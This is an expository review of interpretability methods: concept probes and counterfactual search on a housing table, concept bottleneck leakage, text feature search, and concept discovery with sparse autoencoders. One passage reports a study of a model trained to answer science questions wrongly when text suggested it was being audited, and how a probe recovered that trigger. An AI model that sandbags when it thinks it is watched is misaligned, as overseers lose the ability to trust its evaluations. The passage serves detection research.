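Hammersborg and Strümke trained a small network to predict house values from the six columns of their Californian table. They then trained a probe for bedrooms per person and searched for changes to five rows that would increase the probe's output.

| Row | Income | House age | Rooms | Bedrooms | Population | Occupants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.009 | 0.000 | +8.999 | +1.560 | +0.121 | −0.223 |
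| 2 | 0.000 | +0.003 | +5.067 | +0.811 | +0.126 | −1.216 |
| 3 | 0.000 | +0.057 | +1.797 | +1.803 | −0.567 | −5.696 |
| 4 | +0.013 | +0.003 | −0.003 | 0.000 | +0.003 | −0.798 |
| 5 | +1.125 | +0.011 | −0.007 | +0.001 | −0.061 | −17.494 |

In the first row, the search added almost six times as much to rooms as to bedrooms and hardly changed the number of occupants. The second row is similar, with a larger fall in occupants. In the third, occupants fell by 5.696, while rooms and bedrooms rose by nearly equal amounts. The fourth is the only clean result, since occupants fell and almost nothing else changed. In the fifth, occupants fell by 17.494 and income rose by 1.125, though income is not part of the ratio.

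The researchers conclude that the network's representation of bedrooms per person is entangled with rooms, and suggest considering rooms, bedrooms and occupants together. However, rooms rose in only three of the five rows and fell very slightly in the other two.

It is also hard to tell how large these changes are, because Hammersborg and Strümke normalised the table before training and give neither the unit of the changes nor the rows they started from. According to Inria's *The California housing dataset*, the median group of homes has 5.2 rooms and 2.8 occupants per household, and three-quarters of the groups have at most 3.3 occupants. These figures can be used to convert the two largest changes under different assumptions about the unit.

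| If one unit means | Rooms added in row 1 | Occupants removed in row 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One room or one person | 9.0 | 17.5 |
| One standard deviation | 22.3 | 181.7 |
| The width of the middle half of the values | 14.5 | 14.9 |

Each figure in the last column would leave at least three-quarters of the groups with a negative number of occupants. If the researchers had instead scaled every column from 0 to 1, a change of 17.494 would be more than 17 times the column's range. The fifth row may have been an extreme case, since one group in the full table has 1,243 occupants per household, but such groups are rare. The fourth row is believable if the unit is one person, because the change would take a median group from 2.8 occupants to 2.0.

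The income change is less extreme. The documentation for skops, a software library, lists an average of 3.87 and a standard deviation of 1.90 for that column, so the fifth row's increase would be 29% of the average if it is in the original units and 55% of the average if it is in standard deviations.

If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 1 in the objective, a change improves on doing nothing only if it moves the probe's output by at least the length of the change. For the fifth row, the output must move by at least 17.5, but the median number of bedrooms divided by the median number of occupants is only 0.37. So the researchers may have used other constants, scaled the concept, or set a target far beyond any normal value. If the target was that extreme, it isn't surprising that the search produced impossible rows.

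### What the extra rooms could mean

Entanglement is one possible reason for the extra rooms, but correlated columns could produce the same result in a network that keeps rooms separate. Suppose an entangled layer mixes the columns into a single activation, equal to 0.5 × bedrooms − 0.2 × occupants + 0.1 × rooms. Every probe that uses this activation will respond to rooms. Now suppose the layer instead copies each column into its own activation. A probe could ignore rooms, but if it is trained on real homes, where the columns are correlated, it may still learn weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The search would then find the same change in both networks.

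An analyst could distinguish these cases by retraining the probe, without changing the network, on rows in which rooms carry no information about bedrooms per person. Weighting or selecting real rows might achieve this if the table has enough unusual homes. The probe on the second layer could then stop using rooms without losing accuracy, while the probe on the first layer would still have to respond to them.

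An easier check is to run the same search without the network, using a probe trained on the raw columns. If this search adds as many rooms, the original result is poor evidence of what the network has learned.

The search may also have left the region where the probe is reliable. The search selects inputs that give the target output, and these need not have more of the concept. An analyst can check this by computing the real ratio for every changed row and comparing it with the probe's output, or by repeating the search with only rows that resemble real ones. If the extra rooms disappear in the repeated search, they probably came from unrealistic inputs.

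Hammersborg and Strümke explain the side effects in chess differently. They searched for positions on a 6×6 board in which a queen is under threat. Many searches also added or removed pieces with no apparent connection to the threat, and some produced no threat at all. The researchers strongly suspect that this happened because searching among whole pieces is difficult, not because of the network's representation. That seems plausible, but a similar doubt applies to the table. Repeating each search from several starting points would help in both cases, since side effects that change from run to run are more likely to come from the search.

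### Changing what should not matter

The converse test keeps the features that define a concept fixed, varies all the others and checks whether the predicted concept changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran this test on concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then use them to predict an output. They define a concept's local region as a smallest set of input features that fully predicts the concept. For the colour of a bird's tail, this would be the pixels that show the tail.

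Their main measure, locality leakage, uses the worst case. Let $g_j(x)$ be the predicted probability of concept $j$ for input $x$. For $k$ concepts, the leakage is

$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x'}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|,$$

where $x'$ must be identical to $x$ inside the local region of concept $j$. A leakage of 0 means that nothing outside the region affects the prediction. A leakage of 1 means that changes outside the region can take a prediction from certain absence to certain presence.

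The researchers drew simple pictures with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape in one position gave no information about the shapes in the others, so a network had no correlations to exploit. They trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers. All of them predicted the concepts perfectly, yet their leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 with seven layers. Changing pixels elsewhere in the picture could therefore turn a confident prediction of "square" into a confident prediction of "triangle".

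This matters for the housing results because it shows that a concept's predicted value can respond to irrelevant inputs even without correlated features. The search for the worst case may produce pictures unlike any real one, so Raman and colleagues added a penalty for moving far from the original picture. Even with the penalty, they found slightly altered pictures with a leakage near 1. Training the networks to resist such changes still left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

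Deeper networks leaked more, even when the researchers held the number of weights constant. Fully connected networks, which are closer to the ones people use for tables, did not show this pattern. With five units per layer, average leakage was 0.63 for one layer and 0.49 for three. With fifteen, it was 0.97 and 0.74. Some of these averages varied by 0.3 or more between runs, so the comparison is rough.

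A milder test covers part of a photograph with black. The network's prediction for a concept should change only if the covered part is the one the concept describes. For bird photographs, the average change was 0.113 when that part was covered and 0.107 when an unrelated part was. For photographs of everyday objects, the corresponding changes were 0.144 and 0.095. In one bird photograph, hiding the tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged, probably because the network inferred it from the rest of the bird.

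Raman and colleagues recommend newer bottleneck models that represent each concept with several numbers or with a measure of uncertainty. These reduced leakage on the simple shapes from 1.000 to 0.724 and 0.635. But they did much worse than the standard model when an unrelated shape was covered. Their predictions changed by 0.355 and 0.329, compared with 0.052 for the standard model.

A third test compares pictures that share a concept but differ in other ways, and takes the largest difference between the predictions for two such pictures for each concept. More varied training data reduced this difference, which fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the photographs when the data included half of the possible combinations of concepts. The test uses only real pictures, but two pictures of white tails also differ in the tails themselves, so the test does not isolate changes outside the local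 region.

The researchers left tables to future work. For bedrooms per person, an analyst would fix bedrooms and occupants and vary the other columns. The worst case needs a limit because a column can take much larger values than a pixel. With the linear probe above, moving the rooms column across the middle half of its real values, from 4.4 to 6.1, changes the output by about 0.16, while moving it from the median to the table's maximum of 141.9 changes the output by 13.7. The local region may not be unique either, since a table that also lists population and number of households allows a second formula for the same ratio.

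### Keeping a changed row plausible

Some recent methods try to change one attribute of a row and adjust the others only as much as necessary. In TabChange, Dahal and colleagues first measure the mutual information between the attribute and each other column. If it is at most 0.1 for every column, they change only that attribute.

Otherwise they train three networks together. An encoder compresses the row into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the row from this list and the attribute's value. They train the third network to predict the attribute from the list alone, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. The list should then describe everything about a person except, for example, their sex. To change the attribute, they give the decoder the same list with a different value.

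TabChange was compared with an autoencoder, whose compressed representation of a row can still contain the old value, and with a diffusion model, which adds noise to a row and then removes it while steering towards the new value. A changed row counted as valid if it obeyed rules mined from the data and no competing method produced a rule-abiding row closer to the original. TabChange had the highest share of valid rows in 8 of 11 tests with a single attribute. When changing sex in a census table, 63.9% of its rows were valid, compared with 32.8% for the autoencoder and 4.8% for the diffusion model.

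Five of those eight wins came from changing only the attribute. The three-network version won only three of its six tests, and it lost badly on a table about public health coverage, where 1.5% of its rows were valid, against 97.4% for the autoencoder. The measure also favours changing only the attribute, because that keeps a row as close as possible to the original. In a table of credit applicants, changing only sex broke the mined rules in 55% of cases, while the autoencoder broke them in 15%. TabChange still won, because its rows that obeyed the rules were closer to the originals.

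Checking one column at a time can also miss a relationship that involves several. Suppose one column records whether a customer pays rent, another whether they have a mortgage, and a third whether exactly one of these is true. If the first two are independent and each is true for half of the customers, the third has no mutual information with either one, though together they determine it. TabChange would change the third column alone, making it contradict the other two.

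TabChange works only for categorical attributes, so it could not raise bedrooms per person by 0.2. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for gene activity that does allow numerical concepts, and tests it on artificial cells whose true altered versions were known.

Plausible changes are useful for checking whether a model behaves strangely on realistic inputs, but they make side effects harder to interpret. Real homes with more bedrooms usually have more rooms, so a good method for generating plausible rows should add both. The added rooms would reflect the housing market, regardless of what the network had learned. An analyst who wants to know what a probe responds to could instead use the chess approach and add a penalty for unrealistic rows to the search, without using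 a generative model to fill in the other columns.

### Searching for words

In text, a step along the gradient of a probe's output almost never lands on another word's embedding, and rounding to the nearest word may return the original word or move much further than intended. Even substituting a real word can make the sentence ungrammatical. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) notes that changing one word's grammatical gender may require changing other words, and uses an algorithm that follows the sentence's grammatical structure to make those changes.

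Hammersborg and Strümke left language models to future work, and later research on searching for texts has come close to their idea. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, introduced a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each possible substitution would help. The algorithm then tries a selection of substitutions and keeps the best. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, it looks for a high value of

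$$f(t)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i ,$$

where $f(t)$ is the quantity to increase and $p_i$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$. The second term favours fluent text. The quantity $f$ can be the activation of one neuron or the activations' extent along any direction, so it could be a linear probe. However, this objective rewards fluency instead of closeness to the original text. It therefore finds a text that activates the probe strongly, which need not be a small edit of the text that the analyst started with.

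*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested such searches on 205 features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. One feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, judging by the existing texts that activated it most, but the search found that famous people from the past activated it even more strongly. For 97.3% of features, the search produced texts with stronger activations than those the language model GPT-4o wrote from a description and examples of the feature. GPT-4o's texts were fluent, but the descriptions could be wrong. One description misled GPT-4o about a feature that the search showed responded mostly to the number "1".

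Using other language models improved the search. In one version, GPT-4o suggests new texts every 50 steps based on the best ones so far. In another, the algorithm keeps the words that activate the feature most, along with some random ones, and a second model fills in the rest. The second version did better than the original search on 60% of features and worse on 37%.

Their closest equivalent to concept backpropagation used a model they had trained to answer science questions wrongly when the text suggested someone was auditing it. A search for texts that made wrong answers more likely never found anything resembling this trigger. They then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger and searched along the probe's direction. The resulting texts were much closer to the trigger and nearly always produced the wrong answers. This is good evidence that the search can recover a concept from a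 probe, although training the probe required examples of that concept.

Searches can also exploit a word's other meanings. In one test, Graham and colleagues looked for a sentence that would make a language model describe a politician's healthcare plan as "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced a nearly meaningless sentence about shingles and fever, which made the medical sense of "rash" more likely. Requiring fluency is meant to discourage such results, but it may not be needed to find out what a feature responds to. *ADAPT* (2026) found that stronger fluency penalties made the search less successful. Three raters also judged texts from a search without this penalty, and the texts that activated a feature more than the usual examples did were overwhelmingly easy to interpret.

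### Turning changed activations back into text

Another approach changes the embedding of a whole text, which is the list of numbers a network computes for it, and then turns the result back into words. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to gender in short biographies. They shifted the embeddings of biographies of men so that their averages and spread matched those for women, or the reverse. A second network then wrote a text to fit the shifted embedding, comparing the embedding of each draft with the target and correcting the draft.

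After the researchers shifted biographies from male to female, readers judged 86% of them to be about women, up from 10% before. In the other direction, the share judged to be about men rose from 3% to 82%. But much more than names and pronouns changed. "Maternal" and "domestic" became more common in the biographies shifted to female, and "developer" in those shifted to male. Some doctors' titles became "Ms". A stronger shift added a specialism in family law and a mention of child custody to a lawyer's biography.

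Avitan and colleagues take these changes as signs of gender bias in the representation. The shift is based on average differences between men's and women's biographies, so it includes any difference in occupation that the embedding captures. As with the extra rooms in the housing table, the changes don't show that the network can't represent gender separately from occupation.

Some of the changes may also come from turning the encoded biographies back into text. To account for this, the researchers compared the results with biographies that they had encoded and rebuilt without any shift. These rebuilt texts often had different numbers, places or wording from the originals. A classifier trained on them identified people's professions with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals, so the process had lost some relevant information. The comparison reduces the problem,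 but the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of the shift from those of rebuilding the text.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) alters a text without rebuilding it from its embedding. A language model normally picks each word partly at random. The method finds a set of random draws that could have produced the original text, changes the model's representation of the concept, and generates the text again with the same draws. Any difference between the two texts then comes from the change to the model, not from new random choices. Several sets of draws can produce the same text, so one original may have several altered versions.

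## Concepts learned from the data instead of named in advance

The methods described so far can test only concepts that someone has already thought of. A bank might test its loan model for age, income and nationality and never learn that the model also responds to how many other loans an applicant sought that month. In concept discovery, an algorithm first finds patterns in a network's activations, and people then work out what the patterns mean. This second step is the difficult one, because a discovered concept is a list of numbers without a name, and a name that fits some of its examples may not fit the rest.

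### A dictionary for tables

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, built XNNTab, a neural network for tabular data whose prediction is a weighted sum of learned concepts. The concepts are the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder inside the network. Training takes four steps.

The researchers first train an ordinary network to predict the class. Write $h$ for the activations of its last hidden layer and $W$ for the weights that turn them into class scores. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild $h$:

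$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mh+b),\qquad \hat h=M^{\top}z .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $z$ measures how active one dictionary entry is, and the matching row of $M$ is that entry's direction in activation space. A penalty pushes the numbers in $z$ towards zero, so that few entries are active at once.

In the third step, they freeze everything except $W$ and retrain it to predict the class from the rebuilt activations $\hat h$, which lets the output layer adapt to whatever the autoencoder lost. The fourth step merges two layers. Nothing nonlinear happens between the dictionary entries and the class scores, so

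$$W\hat h=W\big(M^{\top}z\big)=\big(WM^{\top}\big)z ,$$

and the single matrix $W'=WM^{\top}$ can replace both layers without changing any prediction. An entry's merged weight for a class is the dot product of the entry's direction and the class's weights in $W$. This is the same calculation as a TCAV derivative at the penultimate layer, with a learned direction in place of a CAV. If the merged weight for "high income" is 0.4, an activation of 3 adds 1.2 to that class's score.

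Elhadri and colleagues compared the network with other models on seven tables. Their measure, macro F1, combines precision and recall for each class, then averages the results.

| Table | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab | Plain network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| Bank customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
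| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.638 |
| Cars | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab loses almost no accuracy by using the dictionary, staying within 0.008 of the plain network on all seven tables. It beats single decision trees on all seven and logistic regression on six. XGBoost, a method that adds up many small trees, beats XNNTab on six, with the largest gap, 0.064, on forest cover.

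### What a rule says about an entry

The merged weights show how much each entry contributes but not what it means. To name the entries, the researchers use a separate program called Skope-rules. For each entry, they collect the training rows that activate it strongly, and the program searches for a rule over the columns that describes these rows. The rule must have a precision of 1, meaning that every row that satisfies it activates the entry strongly. Among the rules that qualify, the researchers keep the one that covers the largest share of the entry's rows, as long as that share is at least 20%.

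These are some of the rules for the census table:

| Rule | Rows that strongly activate the entry | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 15,294 | 76% |
| At most 20.5 years old, at most 24.5 working hours a week | 1,758 | 43% |
| Female, at most 18.5 years old, at most 24.5 working hours a week | 978 | 24% |
| Capital gain above 26,532, not listed as "other relative" | 226 | 82% |
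| Capital gain above 26,532, not in farming or fishing, more than 18 working hours a week | 225 | 81% |

The third rule covers 236 rows and leaves 742 unexplained. Some of the unexplained rows may describe young men, or older women with short working hours. The rule does not show that the entry has much to do with women, because the program may have added "female" only to exclude a few rows that activate the entry weakly. Such a rule gives a sufficient condition for a strong activation, but a name for the entry should also cover most of the other strong activations.

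An entry with low coverage can still be meaningful, because a rule joins comparisons with AND and many simple concepts do not have that form. If an entry responds to customers who pay rent or have a mortgage but not both, a single rule can describe only one of the two groups, so it covers only 50% when they are equally large. Comparisons between columns cause the same problem. If two columns are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an entry responds strongly when the second is larger than the first, the best rule is "first column at most 0.5 and second above 0.5". That rule covers a quarter of all rows, which is half of the entry's rows. An entry for bedrooms per person would have a similar problem. Skope-rules produces several rules for an entry, each covering a different part of its rows, and reporting all of them would describe the entry more fully than keeping one.

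Elhadri and colleagues also had to set a threshold for what counts as a strong activation. They tried five for each table and chose the one that gave the most entries a rule. Some entries still had no rule, though every active entry contributes to the prediction. In an earlier version of the work, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), a stricter threshold on the census table gave rules with higher coverage but left more entries without a rule. The later experiments showed no such regular pattern on the spam table.

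The number of active entries is another obstacle. On average, 3.3 entries are active in a decision about spam, 28.7 in one about census income and 115 in one about forest cover. Most rules have only two or three conditions, but few people would read 115 of them to understand one prediction. The forest-cover dictionary has only 175 entries, so about two-thirds of them are active at a time, which is not very sparse. Many rules also repeat one another, as the last two in the table do. The earlier paper acknowledges this redundancy and leaves pruning the rules to future work.

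### Learning which columns belong together

TabCBM, the tabular concept bottleneck model from Zarlenga and colleagues, builds column selection into the network. According to Gupta and Narayanan, it learns a mask for each concept, which shows the columns the concept draws on, and a score, which shows how strongly the concept is present in a row. In the housing table, a mask could keep bedrooms and occupants and hide the other four columns. The network would then compute the concept's score from bedrooms and occupants, possibly with a nonlinear function.

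A mask shows which columns can affect the concept at all, which an analyst could only guess from a rule found afterwards. But it does not give the formula, so the analyst would still have to plot the score against the two columns to see how the network combines them.

Zarlenga and colleagues report that TabCBM predicts at least as well as competing methods on artificial and real tables. They also tested whether it discovers concepts known to exist. This is easy to check with artificial data, because whoever generates the data builds the concepts into it and can compare them with what the network finds. The gene-expression data in these tests were also artificial, modelled on measurements of single cells. Recovering a built-in concept shows that the method can work when such a concept exists and affects the answer. It is weaker evidence that the method works on real cells, because nobody knows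 the full list of concepts there.

The network can train with labels for some concepts or for none. If "irregular heartbeat" is a labeled concept, a doctor who sees that the model has wrongly predicted it can correct it, and the model recomputes its output. Zarlenga and colleagues found that such corrections improved performance. A concept learned without labels is harder to correct because the doctor first has to work out what it means.

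### Learned excerpts

For texts, one solution is to require every concept to be a passage that people can read. *Rationalization through Concepts* presents such a model, ConRAT, which has three parts. The first selects a run of, say, 20 words from a review for each concept. The second identifies which concepts are present in the review. The third computes class scores from each excerpt separately and adds them, with a fixed weight for each concept.

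Without further constraints, all the concepts could settle on the same telling sentence. Training therefore penalises overlap. Let $M$ have one row per concept, with a 1 for each chosen word and a 0 for every other word. If every excerpt has $\ell$ words, the penalty is

$$\big\lVert MM^{\top}-\ell I\big\rVert_F^2 .$$

Each diagonal entry of $MM^{\top}$ is the number of words in one excerpt, and each other entry is the number of words that two excerpts share. Subtracting $\ell I$ sets the diagonal to zero, so two excerpts that share three words add 3² twice, or 18, to the penalty. Another penalty discourages excerpts with similar internal representations.

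The main test used beer reviews. In 994 of them, people had marked the sentences about appearance, aroma, palate, taste and the overall impression. The researchers trained ConRAT only on whether the overall rating was high or low. It learned ten concepts. The researchers kept the five that overlapped least and matched them by hand to the five aspects. With 20-word excerpts, the average F1 score against the marked sentences was 44.9%. The best competing method reached 34.8%, although its training used the rating for each aspect. With 10-word excerpts, the gap was much smaller (28.0% against 25.5%).

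Online workers then saw single excerpts and guessed both the aspect and whether the opinion was favourable. They were right most often with ConRAT's excerpts. A guess counted only if it named the right aspect. For ConRAT, this was presumably the aspect that the researchers had matched to the concept, so the test depends on their matching.

Removing the overlap penalty made the learned concepts less readable but the rating predictions more accurate. In a version with five concepts and 10-word excerpts, the F1 score fell from 26.9% to 18.4%, while the accuracy of the rating prediction rose from 89.6% to 91.1%. The researchers attribute the gain in accuracy to spurious correlations.

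### Factorising the activations of a text classifier

ConRAT requires a new model. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, explain a classifier after training by splitting its activations into parts. They take sentences from the reviews that the model assigns to one class, record the last layer's activations for each sentence, and stack them into a matrix $A$. They then look for two smaller matrices with

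$$A\approx UW^{\top},\qquad U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one sentence. For example, the activations (3, 1, 2) equal one times the concept (1, 1, 0) plus two times the concept (1, 0, 1). The entries of $U$ and $W$ cannot be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. The activations must also be non-negative, so Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU to the classifier.

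To rank the concepts, they multiply the entries of $U$ by random masks $m$ and observe how the output $Y$ varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of this variation that remains, on average, when all the other masks are fixed:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid m_j,\ j\neq i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

The index includes interactions between concepts. Suppose two masks are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Changing either mask alone always changes the output, so both concepts get an index of 1, although neither mask predicts the output by itself. The two indices add up to 2, so they are not percentages of a prediction.

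Finally, the method removes one word or clause at a time from a sentence and measures how much the amount of each concept falls. The researchers read the most influential words and choose a name for each concept, such as "boring/stupid movie" or "middling movie" for film reviews. They acknowledge that another reader might choose different names.

On the beer reviews, COCKATIEL's average F1 score over four aspects was 47% with 20 concepts, compared with 40.9% for ConRAT with 20-word excerpts. With 10 concepts and 10-word excerpts, the scores were 45.5% and 23.8%. The comparison is loose because the number of concepts and the length of an excerpt are different settings. A 10-word excerpt cannot cover a long marked sentence, which lowers ConRAT's recall. Jourdan and colleagues also picked the concept with the highest F1 score for each aspect, using the same annotated reviews they used for the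 evaluation. COCKATIEL's advantage was mostly in recall. With 20 concepts, its precision was 40.6%, slightly below ConRAT's 43.8% with 20-word excerpts.

A test on film reviews measured faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation describes what drives the model. The researchers deleted concepts from the activations in order of their Sobol index. The class score fell faster than with a random order and much faster than with the reverse order. This supports the ranking but does not test the names, since the result would be the same if "boring/stupid movie" were called "concept 7".

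### Sparse autoencoders on text classifiers

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough comparison of methods for discovering concepts in text classifiers. It applies five methods, each required to find 20 concepts, to seven language models and four datasets covering news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment.

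ClassifSAE adds a small classifier and a penalty to a sparse autoencoder. The classifier must reproduce the language model's predicted label from a chosen group of dictionary entries, which gathers the relevant concepts in that group. The penalty applies to any entry that is active in more than about 10% of sentences.

The researchers measured a concept's influence by switching it off in the sentences where it was active and counting how often the predicted class changed. To measure whether a concept has a consistent meaning, they used a separate network to convert the sentences that activate it into lists of numbers, which are similar for similar sentences. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the average similarity between these sentences exceeds the average for pairs of sentences in the dataset. The results for three of the seven models, averaged over the four datasets,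 were as follows.

| Method | BERT: changed / similarity | GPT-J: changed / similarity | Llama: changed / similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 6.6% / 0.25 | 2.9% / 0.26 | 2.4% / 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 29.7% / 0.18 | 26.2% / 0.06 | 7.3% / 0.10 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 2.0% / 0.31 | 9.0% / 0.15 | 16.0% / 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 9.9% / 0.45 | 12.0% / 0.47 | 17.6% / 0.37 |

HI-Concept, whose training rewards concepts that change the prediction, had the most influential concepts on six of the seven models, and ClassifSAE had the most consistent concepts on six. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods trade influence against interpretability. Part of this trade-off is probably due to how common the concepts are. HI-Concept's concepts were active in 39% to 62% of sentences on average, and the sentences in half of a dataset can hardly be much more alike than those in the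 whole dataset.

The similarity score also doesn't detect when a concept only repeats the label. In the news data, a concept that just means "sports" would bring together similar sentences and change the prediction when switched off. ClassifSAE's small classifier might encourage such concepts, though Le Bail and colleagues show finer ones, such as one for cybersecurity and spam within technology news. Comparing each concept's score with the average similarity inside its class would show how typical these finer concepts are.

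People still have trouble interpreting the entries. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 6,144 entries on a news classifier and built a tool, SAEfarer, that ranks entries by the model's errors. A user can ask, for example, which entries are active in science articles that the model labels as business. This shows where an entry is active, but not whether it causes the error.

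Five doctoral students who study interpretability each explored the model for half an hour. They liked the rankings, but some entries had no clear meaning, and others did not respond to similar text that a student typed in. One reason is that the tool showed only a few words around the strongest activation, which also depends on the rest of the article. Some entries with high error rates came from snippets that looked ambiguous, and without the whole article the students could not tell whether the model or the label was wrong.

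### Swapping genes to find what drives a concept

Data on gene activity in single cells form a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. Naming learned concepts is especially hard here because nobody can recognise a concept by looking at thousands of such numbers. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-Seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the representations of immune cells in two networks pretrained on such data, with 5,000 concepts for scGPT and 500 for scVI.

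If 70% of the cells that activate a concept are of one type, an analyst might name the concept after that type. The analyst could also base the name on the genes whose activity differs most between cells with and without the concept. Both methods rely on correlation. Cells of one type share many active genes, and a list of genes that differ would include them all even if the network used only a few.

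Claye and colleagues instead change the input. They take one of the ten cells that activate the concept most and find the cells with the most similar representations that do not activate it at all. Then they replace the first cell's value for a single gene with the value from one of these neighbours. Write $u(x)$ for the concept's activation in cell $x$, and $x_{g\leftarrow x'}$ for the cell with gene $g$ copied from neighbour $x'$. The gene's importance is

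$$a_g=u(x)-u\big(x_{g\leftarrow x'}\big),$$

averaged over the ten cells and three neighbours for each. If a concept's activation is 2.0 and falls to 1.4 after the swap, the gene scores 0.6.

The researchers compared this ranking with the correlational one by swapping more and more genes, starting from the top of each list. The concept's activation fell further with their ranking, which suggests that the genes that differ most between the cells are often not the ones the network relies on for the concept. However, the test favours their method because their ranking is itself based on the effect of swaps.

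Swapping one gene at a time can also miss genes that matter together. For example, a concept may be active when either of two genes is active. When both are active, swapping only one doesn't change the concept, so both genes score zero.

An immunologist then examined 20 concepts and 20 individual neurons from each network without knowing which were which. The concepts were easier to interpret than the neurons, but nearly half of the concepts had no interpretation from either the immunologist or an automatic search of known biological processes. The search covers only processes that biologists have already catalogued, and 5,113 of scVI's 8,000 input genes are not linked to any of them.

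The two kinds of name did not always agree. For one scVI concept, the immunologist wrote "activated antigen-presenting cells", while the search returned regulation of the NF-kappaB signalling pathway. The names could describe different aspects of the same cells, but each on its own would give a reader a different idea of the concept.

Some concepts reappeared when the researchers trained a new autoencoder on a second collection of immune cells. In one matched pair of concepts, the ten most important genes did not overlap but belonged to the same family, so comparing only gene names would have missed the match.

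The swaps show which genes the network responds to, but not which genes control others in a living cell. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined scGPT and another network, Geneformer. The dictionaries learned from these networks reflected known pathways and genes that are active together, but contained little about which genes regulate which. A biologist could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the cell even from a faithful explanation of the network.

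### Extra information in a concept

A concept bottleneck model predicts its output using only a number for each concept. The concepts explain the output completely only if each number carries no information beyond its concept. Leakage occurs when a number also carries other information about the answer.

Suppose a bank's model outputs 0.8 for the concept "pays rent" when a renter will repay a loan and 0.9 when a renter will default. Both numbers round to "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate. But a final layer can still separate the two renters by computing $20(p-0.85)$, where $p$ is the concept output, which gives −1 for the first and 1 for the second. An explanation would attribute the predicted default to paying rent, even though both renters pay rent.

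Leakage can also make corrections harmful. If an expert correctly confirms that the first customer pays rent and sets the concept to 1, the score rises from −1 to 3, and the model's prediction changes from no default, which was correct, to default.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to these models' training objective, which requires an internal number $z_j$ to predict concept $c_j$ but does not prevent it from containing other information. The paper proposes penalising any information in $z_j$ beyond what is needed to predict $c_j$.

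Corrections need care because an expert supplies a concept, but the rest of the network takes a value of $z_j$ as input, and many values may fit the same concept. The usual models therefore use yes/no concepts and set the predicted probability to $\sigma(z_j)$, as a yes/no probe does with its weighted sum. Since $\sigma$ never reaches 1, someone still has to choose a value of $z_j$ to mean "present", such as 3, which gives a probability of 0.95.

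Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the final layer would stop the leak in the bank example, but not in general. Ten rounded concepts still have 1,024 combinations, and a network that learns concepts without labels can use those combinations to encode the answer. ConRAT could do something similar with whole excerpts. The part that chooses them reads the entire review, so it could pick one meaningless phrase from favourable reviews and another from unfavourable ones. The workers succeeded in guessing the opinion from the excerpts, which suggests that ConRAT did not mainly work this way.

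Some models represent each concept with several numbers instead of one, which leaves more room for leakage. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that corrections helped such a model less than they should, and suggested leakage as the reason. The paper's model learns how concepts depend on one another, so a correction to one can update the others. If an expert changes "student" to "yes", the model might also raise the probability of "under 25". With only a few corrections, it improved more than its competitors, but updating related concepts does not by itself remove leaked information.

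Leaked information can be useful when the labelled concepts leave out something that matters for the answer. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) examines inputs that differ from the training data, where the leaked information may be misleading and correcting the concepts does not fix it. Its model, MixCEM, is designed to use leaked information only when an input resembles the training data. This protects predictions on unusual inputs, but on ordinary ones the named concepts are still only part of the explanation.

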